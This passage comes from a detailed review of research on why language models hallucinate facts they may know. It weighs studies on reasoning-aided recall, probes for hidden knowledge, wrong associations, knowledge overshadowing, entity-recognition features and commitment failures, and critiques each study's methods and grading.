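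Chance also produces some apparent recoveries. Suppose a model always passes three of the questions and has an even chance of answering the fourth correctly on each try. It needs at least five correct answers out of eight to pass that question, which happens about 36% of the time. About 36% of such facts that failed the first round would therefore pass a second round with no help. Others would pass the first round and fail the second, and Calderon and colleagues note that some facts the model knew directly became unknown with thinking. The 40–65% counts only the recoveries, so the net benefit is smaller.

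They also report that thinking helps most where direct recall is weakest. In Gemini-3-Pro, thinking raised recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones, which narrowed the gap between them. But the model had failed to recall many more of the rare facts without thinking, and thinking recovered a smaller share of those failures, about 55% compared with 73% for popular facts. The shares were closer for GPT-5, which recovered roughly 73% of its failures on reversed questions and 70% on ordinary ones.

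### Whether more varied answers could explain the recovery

Thinking might help simply by making a model's answers more varied. If a model gives the same wrong answer eight times without thinking but a range of answers with thinking, one or two of those may be right by luck. The model would then appear to have recalled the fact, although its access to the fact hadn't improved.

Calderon and colleagues tested this by separating how often a model gives the right answer at least once from how often it gives it consistently. For each question, they took the observed share of right answers, p̂, and estimated the chance that a fresh set of eight would contain at least m right ones:

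P(K ≥ m) = Σ C(8, j) · p̂^j · (1 − p̂)^(8 − j), summed from j = m to 8

where K is the number of right answers in the fresh set. They counted the questions for which this chance exceeded one half and repeated the calculation for each value of m. With two right answers out of eight, p̂ is 0.25. The chance of at least one right answer in a new set is then about 90%, but the chance of at least seven is about 0.04%. Extra variety can raise the count when m is low. It can't make a model give the same right answer nearly every time.

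In Gemini and GPT-5 models trained to reason, thinking increased both the number of questions with at least one right answer and the number with consistently right answers, which is good evidence against variety as the main cause. Calderon and colleagues also prompted Gemma 3 to reason step by step. In the 4B, 12B and 27B versions, this increased the first number but reduced the second, as extra variety would. GPT-4.1, prompted in the same way, improved modestly on both. The case for better recall is therefore much stronger for models trained to reason, although these models also differ from Gemma in size and in other ways.

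This test does not rule out a subtler version of the variety explanation. A model may list several candidates within a single piece of reasoning and then pick the one it recognises, which would make its final answers more consistent. The model would still need the stored fact to recognise the right candidate, but part of the improvement would come from searching more widely before choosing.

In *Beyond Reasoning*, three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered each question 32 times without reasoning, and taking the most common answer improved accuracy only marginally. Reinforcement learning on right and wrong answers raised accuracy by about 27% in relative terms, on questions about facts that weren't in the training set. It corrected 6–13% of the errors where the right answer hadn't appeared in 128 earlier samples, and about 84% of those where it had appeared in at least 65. The 6–13%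 fits failed recall well, because the model could hardly produce those answers before training. But in the second group the right answer already appeared in more than half the samples, so correcting those errors looks more like repairing a selection failure. An improvement in accuracy therefore doesn't show which kind of error the training fixed.

### What the extra text does

*Thinking to Recall* investigates how reasoning helps, using Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, in which users can turn reasoning on or off. The questions came from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 difficult factual questions, and from four relations in EntityQuestions, a set built from templates. For each question, the team estimated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If a single answer is right with probability p, this is

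pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Reasoning must have helped with answers that were very unlikely without it, because its advantage in the experiments persisted up to 100 samples and often widened. If reasoning had only made fairly accessible answers more likely, for example by raising the chance that a single answer is correct from 5% to 15%, single-answer accuracy would have tripled. But pass@100, the chance that at least one of 100 answers is correct, would have exceeded 99% either way, so the advantage would have almost disappeared.

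Pass@100 is vulnerable to the variety problem because a wider range of guesses raises the score. This is less of a concern in this study because the answers for its four relations are spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, which are hard to guess, and because reasoning also improved the accuracy of single answers.

The team identified two mechanisms, the first of which they call a computational buffer. Because the model makes a new pass for every token, more text gives it more computation before it answers, even if the text is meaningless. To test this, the team replaced the reasoning of Gemini-2.5-Flash with "Let me think." repeated to the original length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with the repeated text on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

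Repeating "Let me think." helped more than writing it once, so the improvement did not come only from putting the model in its reasoning mode, which training may have favoured. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew up to about 2,048 tokens of filler and then declined, and filler never matched real reasoning. In one example, Gemini gave 2019 as the year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It gave the correct year, 2018, after real reasoning or long filler, but not after short filler. The filler contains no information about Pennington, so the information used by the extra computation must have been in the parameters or the question.

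The second mechanism is factual priming, in which related facts in the reasoning help the model recall the answer. The team extracted these facts, removed any that restated the question or linked an answer to it, and gave the rest to Gemini with reasoning turned off. Gemini did better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length. When the facts replaced the original reasoning, with reasoning turned on, the model matched its full performance on EntityQuestions.

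Some of this benefit may have come from the model picking the answer's name out of the list, because the filter kept statements that mentioned the right answer in another context. When the team removed every mention of the answer, the facts helped less, but still more than the meaningless text did. The priming effect therefore seems real, though smaller than the main comparison suggests.

Priming can also cause wrong answers. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of final answers were right when all the facts in the reasoning were correct, but only 32.2% when at least one was false. Much of this difference is because harder questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. A smaller difference remained when the team compared reasoning with and without false facts on the same question. This is consistent with false facts causing some errors but doesn't prove that they do, since a sample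 that starts badly for another reason could contain both a false fact and a wrong answer.

Even models trained to reason don't seem to use these mechanisms fully. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four such models on general-knowledge questions, with and without an instruction to think step by step. The models reasoned better about remembered facts with the instruction, although they don't need it for mathematics or coding. The study also found that reinforcement learning can improve this kind of reasoning. Some of the facts that Calderon and colleagues classified as unrecoverable may therefore be ones the models didn't search for well.

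### Whether the model infers the answer

Reasoning could also help a model use other facts to work out an answer that it hasn't stored or can't retrieve. Calderon and colleagues give the example of where the band Oasis played its first show. A model might recall that Oasis formed in Manchester, that the Boardwalk was a well-known club in the city in the 1990s, and that new bands often played there. "The Boardwalk" would then be a good guess even if the model had no stored link between the club and the band's first show.

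Calderon and colleagues mainly reply that the questions are single-hop, meaning that one stored fact is enough to answer them, so recall is the simpler explanation. But a model could still answer a single-hop question by inference. The Oasis question is single-hop, for example, and a model could infer the answer from what it knows about Manchester's clubs. The low recovery rate for unencoded facts doesn't settle the matter either, because a model that never stored where Oasis first played may also know little about those clubs. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that inference would partly predict the same pattern.

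Inference is a serious possibility because models are poor at combining remembered facts without writing them down. *ImplicitHop* (2026) asked models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families questions that required a chain of facts, with reasoning turned off. Although the models knew every fact, they answered only 37–64% of two-step questions correctly from memory, and at most 12% of those with four or more steps. When the prompt supplied the facts, under invented names, they answered at least 94% correctly on chains of up to three steps. With reasoning on, a model can write down the first fact and use it to find the next, so an improvement on a two-fact question doesn't show that the model had trouble recalling either fact.

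An example that *Thinking to Recall* treats as a clear case of factual priming could equally be a short derivation. Without reasoning, Gemini-2.5-Flash answered "Jitari Malla" when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. It also answered correctly without reasoning when the prompt supplied that list with the statement about the tenth king removed. The list replaces "Who was the tenth king?" with the easier question "Who came after the ninth?". The model still has to recall Birendra, but it does so through his place in the succession and may never have stored the fact that he was tenth.

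Multi-step questions in SimpleQA-Verified didn't clearly gain more from reasoning than simple ones in any of the three models, as they should have if inference were the main benefit. But only about a tenth of the questions were multi-step, so the estimates are uncertain and could hide a moderate difference. The results with meaningless filler are better evidence, because the model can't use filler to record an intermediate fact and read it back. The model could still combine facts silently during the extra passes, but the simpler explanation is that it recalled the answer. Better recall is probably the main reason reasoning helps with simple questions, with inference contributing to an unknown share of the gains.

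### Right answers that a model almost never produces

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for stored facts without relying on reasoning. They asked Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B about 1,700 questions on the same four relations and sampled 1,000 answers to each, adding the right answer if it hadn't appeared. They then measured how well different scores ranked the candidates:

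K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

Some of the scores used only the model's output probabilities, including the probability of generating the answer and the probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The internal score came from a linear probe applied to the hidden state after the model had processed the question together with a candidate answer.

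The probe ranked the answers better than any output score did in every combination of model and relation. Its average K was 40% higher in relative terms (57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama). Gekhman and colleagues call this difference hidden knowledge.

For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right. Yet for 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2% under stricter conditions, which also required the right answer to have a generation probability below 1%.

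Luck is unlikely to explain much of this. Nine per cent of all questions is about a sixth of those where sampling failed. Ranking candidates at random would do that well only if each question had about five distinct wrong answers, and 1,000 samples of a spouse's name will usually contain far more.

A more serious concern is that a probe can seem to reveal hidden knowledge when most of the information has already reached the model's output. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, but the model always answered yes. A probe ranked a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one 96% of the time, compared with 89% for the difference between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no". Most of the information had therefore reached the output, where a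 constant bias towards "yes" overrode it.

This problem doesn't undermine *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on the order of the scores, which a constant bias doesn't change. Another result from Villuri and colleagues raises a stronger objection. When models generated their own answers, ten features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. A probe's score may therefore depend partly on how an answer looks. This could matter in *Inside-Out*, where the added right answers came from a database, while the wrong ones came from random sampling and may have included malformed names. However, Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe to favour answers the model had generated by greedy decoding. A probe that had only learned to favour likely answers would have ranked the unsampled right answers low.

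If the probe does detect stored facts, these cases fit failed recall closely, because the model has enough information to recognise the right answer when given it but almost never produces it from the question alone. However, the experiment doesn't show what happened in the middle layers while the model was answering, so the right answer could have appeared there before another replaced it. Gekhman and colleagues also used only one wording per question, and a different wording might have produced some of the missing answers.

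In one of their examples, Gemma was asked "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" and gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" only 0.012. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above all four wrong candidates, which raised K from 3/8 under the generation probability to 8/8. But it scored "Volvo Buses" at only 0.465, slightly more likely wrong than right. The model may have had trouble retrieving the bus manufacturer, but "BMW" is the correct maker of a different B58, a fact the model had probably also stored, rather than a default reply like "not clear".

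## The case that the model retrieves a wrong association

"BMW" is a wrong answer to the question about the Volvo B58, but not an arbitrary one. Some researchers think many hallucinations arise this way, with the model recalling information it has stored about the subject, but information that answers a different question.

The standard example is the link between Barack Obama and Chicago, which a model learns because text about Obama often mentions the city. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues point out that this link could lead a model to complete both "Barack Obama studied in the city of" and "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". They treat the first sentence as true and the second as an error, since Obama was born in Honolulu. However, Obama taught in Chicago and studied elsewhere, so "taught in" would have been a better example.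 On this view, the same process produces both right and wrong answers.

### Sorting errors by their dependence on the subject

Cheang and colleagues released their study in 2025 and a revised version in July 2026. The study uses triples about people from Wikidata, a public database, with four relations: father, mother, spouse and date of birth. They left out relations whose answers can vary in detail, such as locations, so the Obama example illustrates their idea but isn't part of their data. They also left out relations such as citizenship, which a model can often guess from a person's name.

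Each relation had a single template, such as "The name of the father of [person] is". Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 each completed 12,293 prompts with greedy decoding. A program compared the name or date in each answer with the database, and another language model judged the answers that didn't match.

The next step was to find out how much each wrong answer depended on the subject. Cheang and colleagues blocked attention to the subject's tokens and compared the model's output probabilities before and after. They measured the change by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

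JS(P, Q) = ½ · KL(P, M) + ½ · KL(Q, M)

KL(P, M) = Σ P(x) · log₂(P(x) / M(x)), summed over all tokens x

Here P is the original distribution, Q is the distribution after blocking and M is the average of the two. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 if blocking changes nothing and 1 if P and Q have no token in common. Suppose there are only two possible answers, with probabilities of 90% and 10%. If blocking changes these to 80% and 20%, the divergence is about 0.01. If it changes them to 10% and 90%, the divergence is about 0.53.

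The threshold was the average divergence for the correct answers. Wrong answers with a divergence above it counted as associated hallucinations, and the rest as unassociated.

| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |
| Associated share of all errors | 16% | 14% |

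By this measure, most of the errors didn't depend strongly on the person in the question.

### How associated errors resemble correct answers

Cheang and colleagues then disrupted the hidden states of the subject, the attention from the last token to the subject, and the hidden states of the last token, one group of layers at a time. The parts that mattered for correct answers also mattered for associated errors. The effects were all weaker in unassociated errors.

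Some of this similarity follows from how they sorted the errors. They acknowledge this for the attention results but regard the other two disruptions as independent confirmation. Disrupting the subject's hidden states isn't a very independent test, however, because information at those positions can reach the last token only through attention. If blocking attention to the name changes the output, corrupting the states that attention reads will usually change it too. The same problem affects their finding that attention adds about as much information from the subject in associated errors as in correct answers.

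The length of the subject's hidden-state vectors is better evidence because it doesn't depend on whether later tokens attend to them. In Llama, their average length was nearly the same for associated errors as for correct answers at every layer. For unassociated errors, it fell to about 95% of that length in layers 10 to 15. The model therefore seems to process the names in associated errors about as fully as those in correct answers. But familiar names tend to have longer vectors anyway, so the length may show only that the name appeared often in training.

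Hidden states at the last token also differed between the two kinds of error. Cheang and colleagues measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Average similarity within every category was about 0.9 in early layers. By layer 25 of Llama's 32, it had fallen to about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated errors, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated errors. The likely reason is that information about each person makes the vectors diverge, and when little of it reaches the last token, they mostly reflect the template, which many prompts share.

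Associated errors also occupied much the same region as correct answers. The silhouette coefficient, a standard measure of separation, is near 0 for overlapping groups and near 1 for well-separated ones. It was 0.397 between unassociated errors and correct answers, but 0.002 between associated errors and correct answers. The sorting didn't guarantee this result, because a wrong answer could have depended heavily on the subject and still had a recognisable internal pattern. The overlap makes associated errors much harder to detect.

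### Why popular subjects matter

Cheang and colleagues divided the people in their data into three groups by Wikipedia page views. For the least popular group, Llama's answers were 5% correct, 1% associated errors and 94% unassociated errors. For the most popular group, they were 52% correct, 14% associated errors and 34% unassociated errors. Associated errors therefore made up about 29% of the errors about the most popular group, compared with about 1% of the errors about the least popular.

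Correct answers were about ten times as common for popular people as for obscure ones, and associated errors were about fourteen times as common, although the 1% figure is rounded. The wrong-retrieval account predicts this, because a model that has stored more about a person has more to recall, including more facts that could answer a different question from the one asked.

These figures also make it likely that most of the associated errors about popular people draw on something the model has stored, rather than only on guesses from the subject's name. Such guessing is a real possibility because three of the four relations ask for a relative's name. But obscure people's names offer the same clues, and associated errors were very rare for them, so clues in the name are seldom enough on their own to push an error over the threshold.

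### What the 16% leaves open

The threshold is a convention, and many correct answers fall below it. If the divergences of the correct answers are spread evenly around their average, half of them are below the threshold. Some errors below it are then likely to draw on stored associations too. If the divergences of all errors that draw on stored associations are spread in the same way as those of the correct answers, the 1,406 associated errors would be only half of the true number, which would be about 2,800, or 32% of all errors. For popular people, the share would be 28 / 48 ≈ 58%. These figures only illustrate how much the estimate depends on the threshold. The result would be different if the spread is uneven or if wrong associations tend to be weaker than right ones.

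A bigger limitation is that the study doesn't check whether the model had stored the right answer. It tested each fact with only one prompt, so it can't show whether the model would have answered correctly under another wording. A model could have stored many facts about a famous politician but not his mother's name, and then answer with the name of another woman linked to him. Calderon and colleagues' results for Gemma 3 models of similar size suggest that such missing facts are common, so many associated errors may occur because the model never stored the answer. The study makes wrong retrieval a plausible cause of hallucinations about known facts but doesn't show how often it causes them.

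It also doesn't identify the associations. A large divergence shows that the subject influenced the answer, but not which stored link was responsible.

### Which words trigger a wrong answer

Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, looked for the parts of a prompt that set off a particular error. They define a subsequence as any selection of tokens in their original order, whether or not the tokens are next to each other. The association between a subsequence s in the input and a piece of output o is

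Ψ(o, s) = log [ P(o in output, given s in input) / P(o in output) ]

If "Elton John" appeared in 0.1% of all outputs but in 5% of outputs to prompts that mention *The Lion King*, the association would be log 50 ≈ 3.9.

The main example uses Olmo-7B, an open model whose training data is public. The text describes a successful singer who was born in New York and whose name starts with "El". Elvis Crespo fits, but the model wrote "Elton John", who was born in England. Adding a sentence saying that the singer had never watched *The Lion King* made "Elton John" more likely. The sentence is no evidence that the singer is Elton John, but he wrote songs for the film, and his name often appears with its title.

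If subsequences occur independently of each other, their associations simply add up:

log P(o | prompt) = log P(o) + Σ Ψ(o, s), summed over the subsequences s in the prompt

When two answers are about equally common overall, the model picks the one with more total support. One very strong trigger can make it pick the wrong answer confidently. It can also pick the wrong answer when neither has much support, but the choice is then close to random. Only the first case is clearly wrong retrieval. The independence assumption is unrealistic for ordinary language, and Sun and colleagues offer the argument as an intuition rather than a proof.

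To find the triggers, the researchers made 512 variants of each prompt by swapping tokens for similar ones, then searched for the subsequence most strongly associated with the error. They tested that subsequence by replacing the rest of the prompt with text ranging from random tokens to sentences written by ChatGPT, and counting how often the same error recurred. When they kept half of the prompt, the error recurred 46.5% of the time in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 42.5% of the time in Olmo-7B. The best results from standard methods for finding influential words were 19.8% and 27.5%, respectively.

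In one case, GPT-4o was asked to summarise a paper from its link on the preprint server arXiv and described "Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization", a different and much better-known paper. It still named the Adam paper when random text replaced everything except fragments of the link.

The averages combine tasks with very different results. In the Llama model, errors recurred 87% of the time on a set of numerical questions but only 29% of the time in biographies, which are closer to ordinary questions of fact. In Olmo, the figure for biographies was 17%. The score is also not adjusted for how often the same output appears anyway, so a common number could score well with almost any trigger. Still, the other methods reached at most 5% on biographies, so the search found triggers that they missed.

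The strongest evidence that these links come from training is a comparison with Olmo's training data. Sun and colleagues calculated what share of the documents containing a trigger also contained the wrong output. This share had a correlation of 0.72 with how often the trigger reproduced the error. The documents needn't be wrong, since a true sentence about Elton John's songs for *The Lion King* is enough to link the two. Like Cheang and colleagues' study, however, this study doesn't establish that the model had also stored the right answer.

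### When a common pattern displaces a rarer fact

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, studied a related problem. When a prompt sets two conditions, A and B, one can dominate the other so much that

P(y | A, B) ≈ P(y | A)

and the model answers almost as if B weren't there. They call this knowledge overshadowing. When they asked Olmo-7B for outstanding female AI scientists, for example, it included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. Men appear far more often in text about the field, and "female" had too little influence to exclude them.

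To control what the models had seen, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned several of them on invented facts. Some questions shared a common answer, while similarly worded questions had a rarer one. The measure of error was

R = P(common answer | rare question) / P(common answer | common question)

The division accounts for common facts that the model hadn't learned properly. In questions about where events took place, R for Llama-2-7B was 51.2% when common examples outnumbered rare ones by 10 to 1, and 74.4% when the ratio was 100 to 1. For the much smaller Pythia-410M, R rose from 30.4% to 60.0%. All the training statements were true within the invented world, so false training data can't explain these errors.

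Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, then trained models from scratch on artificial data and fitted a formula:

R(P) = α · log(P / P₀)

P is the ratio of common to rare examples, and α and P₀ are fitted constants. Each doubling of the ratio therefore adds the same amount to the error rate. The error rate followed the same pattern as model size increased and as a smaller share of the prompt set the rare question apart. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only one of the seven words, "singer", counts as distinctive, and the model answered "Kim Jong Un". Formulas fitted to the artificial data predicted error rates in fine-tuned models with an average relative error of 8%.

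The formula can hold only over a limited range, because an error rate can't exceed 100%. In an artificial test from 2024, Llama-2-7B reached that limit at a ratio of 100 to 1. The effect of model size is also less clear than the formula implies. In the same test, the average error rate for the Pythia models rose only from 77.3% at 160 million parameters to 82.1% at 2.8 billion, and was nearly flat in between. At 100 to 1, the smallest model did worse than the largest. For factual recall in general, Calderon and colleagues' Gemma 3 results suggest that larger models make fewer errors.

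A fact's presence in the training data doesn't prove that the model stored it. If the model had never learned the rare answer, it might give the common one just as often. A correction method from the 2025 study provides better evidence. It hides the overshadowed words to make a second prompt, X′, and rescores each plausible answer token:

score(y) = log P(y | X) − log P(y | X′)

A token gets a high score if the overshadowed words make it more likely, even if the common answer still has a higher probability. On a test of overshadowed facts, this method raised the share of exactly right answers from 20.8% to 46.8% for Llama-2-7B-chat, and from 21.6% to 49.5% for Mistral-7B. The method supplies no new information and considers only tokens with at least 1% of the top token's probability. The overshadowed words must therefore have given the right answer some support in most of the cases it corrected,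 though a few corrections could be luck. These cases are good candidates for known facts that a stronger association displaced. But the right answer may not have been a leading candidate, since the method can choose a token with only 1% of the top token's probability.

Zhang and colleagues also give examples from larger models. When asked who wrote the paper "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures", DeepSeek-V3 named Kaplan, who wrote a better-known paper on scaling laws. GPT-4o correctly gave a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box a 0% chance of being alive, but it raised the chance to 50% when a longer prompt described the rest of the famous thought experiment. The correct first answer shows that the error isn't simple ignorance. But the prompt included the fact that the cat was dead, so the model failed to use information it had been given rather than to recall a stored fact.

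Overshadowing may occur because knowledge pathways compete in the model's attention heads, as *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) reports.

### When a familiar name prevents a refusal

A model that lacks a fact or can't retrieve it could decline to answer. Whether it does seems to depend partly on whether it recognises the name in the question.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied this in Gemma 2 2B and 9B with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder approximates a hidden state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set:

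x ≈ b + Σ aⱼ · dⱼ

where b is a constant, each dⱼ is a direction, and most of the strengths aⱼ are zero. Individual directions often correspond to recognisable concepts. The team asked about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model gave at least two of its attributes correctly, and unknown if it got all of them wrong.

Across all four types, some directions were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones. One direction for unknown entities responded to the misspelled name "Michael Joordan". The team then added these directions to the hidden states of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Adding the unknown-entity direction made the model refuse almost all of 100 questions. Adding the known-entity direction slightly reduced refusals, and in one case the model invented an answer about a made-up player, Wilson Brown.

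*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which Anthropic published in its Transformer Circuits Thread in 2025, describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers traced which of the model's features raised or lowered the score of a chosen output. In a conversation with a user, "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for known entities suppress them. When asked which sport the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and named no sport. For Michael Jordan, the known-entity features were active and the model answered "basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the known-entity features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

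An error can occur when the name is familiar but the requested detail is missing. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". This is a famous paper in Karpathy's field, deep learning, but he isn't one of its authors. Several of the known-entity features were weakly active. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Claude refused to answer.

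The error seems to have two stages. The familiar name prevents the model from refusing, and a stored association between Karpathy and deep learning then leads it to a plausible title. Only the second stage is wrong retrieval. The researchers assumed that the model didn't know any paper by Karpathy well enough to name it. If another prompt had produced a correct title, this would have been a known-fact hallucination, and the researchers would still have needed to explain why the model gave the wrong title instead.

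Both studies had to intervene strongly to get these effects. Ferrando and colleagues added vectors about twice as long as the hidden states themselves, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In Claude, activating the features for unfamiliar names wasn't enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and the researchers say they have found only part of the mechanism. This mechanism also can't fully explain why associated errors are more common for popular people, because Cheang and colleagues found that pattern in base models, which haven't been trained as assistants and so haven't been trained to refuse.

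The same mechanism could also cause failed recall. Ferrando and colleagues found that the attention heads that extract facts attend more to the names of known entities. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced this attention even when the model knew the entity. If that direction became active by mistake, the model might not retrieve a fact it had stored. A later update in the Transformer Circuits Thread describes a similar case, in which Claude's "I don't know" features became more active when it played a preschool child, although it normally knew the answer to the question. Llama-2's reply that Isaac Barrow's field was "not clear" could have a similar cause, but Jiang and colleagues didn't look for such features.

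## The case that the right answer is available but not chosen

Jiang and colleagues found that late layers in Llama-2 sometimes lowered the probability of the right answer after it had been rising. If such selection failures are common, many of them should also be visible in the output probabilities from which the program picks the first answer token.

Two studies from 2026, with several authors in common, examined whether the right answer is available to a model when it gives a wrong one. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (May), Yeom, Sok and colleagues measured how much probability the right answer had when the model answered wrongly. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (October), Sok, Yeom and colleagues supplied the first token of the right answer and checked whether the model could finish it.

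### Adding up the names of one answer

Greedy decoding compares single tokens, but an answer with several names can begin with several different tokens. Yeom and colleagues therefore add up their probabilities:

P_mass = Σ P(v | question), summed over all tokens v in S

Here S is the set of tokens that can begin an accepted name of the right answer. The dataset usually accepts 5 to 20 names per question, and S contains the first token of each name written with and without capitals and a leading space. S typically has 12 to 20 members.

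In the Saint Basil's Cathedral example, the total of 0.501 consists of 0.244 for "Saint", 0.131 for "C", 0.115 for "St" and about 0.011 for the other accepted starts. If the cathedral had only one name and its first token had all 0.501, that token would have been more likely than "Mos", at 0.312, and the model would have started its answer correctly.

The total can overstate the model's support for the cathedral. "C" may begin "Cathedral of Vasily the Blessed", another name for the building, but it can also begin "Church of the Savior on Blood", which is in Saint Petersburg. The probability of a full name is

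P(name) = P(first token) × P(rest of the name | first token)

and P_mass leaves out the second factor. It is therefore an upper limit on the probability of the listed names.

### How often the right answer keeps a fifth of the probability

Yeom and colleagues tested nine instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests, and their base models. Each model answered 3,000 questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They called a wrong answer a commitment failure if P_mass was at least 0.2 at the first token.

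The table shows six of the instruction-tuned models. The last two columns split the commitment failures by whether the model's first token was an accepted start for the right answer.

| Model | Wrong answers | Commitment failures, % of wrong answers | Accepted first token, % | Other first token, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 2,751 | 16.5 | 13.5 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2,117 | 31.5 | 25.5 | 6.0 |
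| Qwen2.5-72B | 1,908 | 40.7 | 34.7 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,559 | 15.7 | 12.4 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,018 | 32.6 | 23.7 | 8.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1,659 | 47.0 | 36.8 | 10.2 |

Across all nine models, the rate ranged from 16% to 47% and rose with size in both families. The number of commitment failures in the Llama models also nearly doubled, from 401 to 780, so the rate didn't rise only because larger models made fewer errors of other kinds. The pattern held at thresholds of 0.1 and 0.4, although the rate for the 70B model changed to 54% and 37%, respectively.

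Yeom and colleagues conclude that larger models more often fail to give the right answer when it is available to them. But a right answer with a probability of 0.2 could be far behind a rival, which could have up to 0.8. And most of the 47% comes from replies that share a first token with the right answer but may have nothing else in common with it.

### Replies that start correctly

About four fifths of the commitment failures began with an accepted first token and went wrong later. In one of the paper's examples, the right answer is Adam Smith and the model says "Adam Levine". If the model gave "Adam" a probability of 0.9, P_mass would be 0.9 even if almost none of that probability was for Smith. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish a first token that was leading to the right answer from one that was leading to a wrong answer, so such cases are poor evidence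 that the right answer was available. Only the remaining fifth, which make up 3–10% of all errors, are selection failures in the strict sense.

In the two largest instruction-tuned models, 77–83% of the replies that started correctly matched an accepted name for at least two tokens, and the model gave the second token a probability close to 1. Yeom and colleagues interpret this as an early commitment to a wrong phrase, such as "George Washington Carver" when the right answer is George Washington. However, they graded replies by substring matching, which normally accepts any reply that contains an accepted name. "George Washington Carver" contains "George Washington", so it should have been marked correct.

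A simpler explanation for some of these cases is that the model gave the right answer but used a form of the name that wasn't on the list. If the list had "Saint Basil's Cathedral" and the model wrote "Saint Basil Cathedral", the match would fail. The model would also be confident about the second token, as Yeom and colleagues observed.

### How much the grading matters

Accuracy figures from other studies suggest that this happened fairly often. Sok and colleagues, who used another language model to judge the replies, found that Llama-3.1-70B scored 90.9% on TriviaQA and 54.0% on Natural Questions. Its score on any mixture of the two sets should fall between these figures, but Yeom and colleagues report 44.7%. Their scores for the three smaller Llama models are also lower than those Sok and colleagues found on Natural Questions alone.

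The difference in prompts must explain part of this gap, since Sok and colleagues gave the models five worked examples. But their judge doesn't seem lenient. An author checked 200 replies from a multilingual test and disagreed with the judge on 14. In 13 of those, the judge had marked a right answer wrong.

If we conservatively assume that all 3,000 questions came from Natural Questions and that grading explains the whole difference, the 70B model would have made 1,380 errors at 54.0% accuracy instead of 1,659. The other 279 recorded errors would be right answers marked wrong. A model usually puts a high probability on the start of an answer it goes on to give, so nearly all of these would have counted as commitment failures. Removing them leaves 501 commitment failures among 1,380 errors, or 36% instead of 47%. If half the questions came from TriviaQA, the same calculation would give more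 misgraded answers than there were commitment failures, so differences in prompting must matter too. Misgrading could also produce some of the rise with model size, because larger models give more right answers that a strict rule can reject.

Another comparison supports the same conclusion. In the 16 models that Sok and colleagues tested, the first token was already right in an average of only 7.4% of errors. Yeom and colleagues report 12% to 37% for commitment failures of this kind. Their figures should be somewhat higher, because they accepted the first token of any listed name while Sok and colleagues accepted only that of the main name, but the gap is large.

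### Where the answer begins

P_mass also depends on reading the probabilities at the right place. Yeom and colleagues read them at the first token of the reply, reasoning that instruction-tuned models answer short questions immediately. But an appendix lists "answer" or "The" as the usual first token for all four instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models. When a reply begins "The answer is", its first token doesn't show whether the answer will be the cathedral or Moscow.

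If a model gave "The" a probability of 0.5 and "Saint" 0.3, then answered wrongly, the case could count as a strict selection failure even though the decisive choice came later. It is unclear how many of the 3–10% are like this. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, avoid the problem by skipping punctuation and openings such as "Answer:" before measuring.

Yeom and colleagues also examined 500 full-sentence replies from Qwen3.5-9B, measuring P_mass at the point where the answer began. According to the main text, the right answer had an average probability of 0.77 there even in wrong replies, which would strongly support selection failure. But an appendix on the same kind of experiment gives a figure near zero. Neither figure is strong evidence until someone resolves the contradiction.

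### Instruction tuning and confident wrong choices

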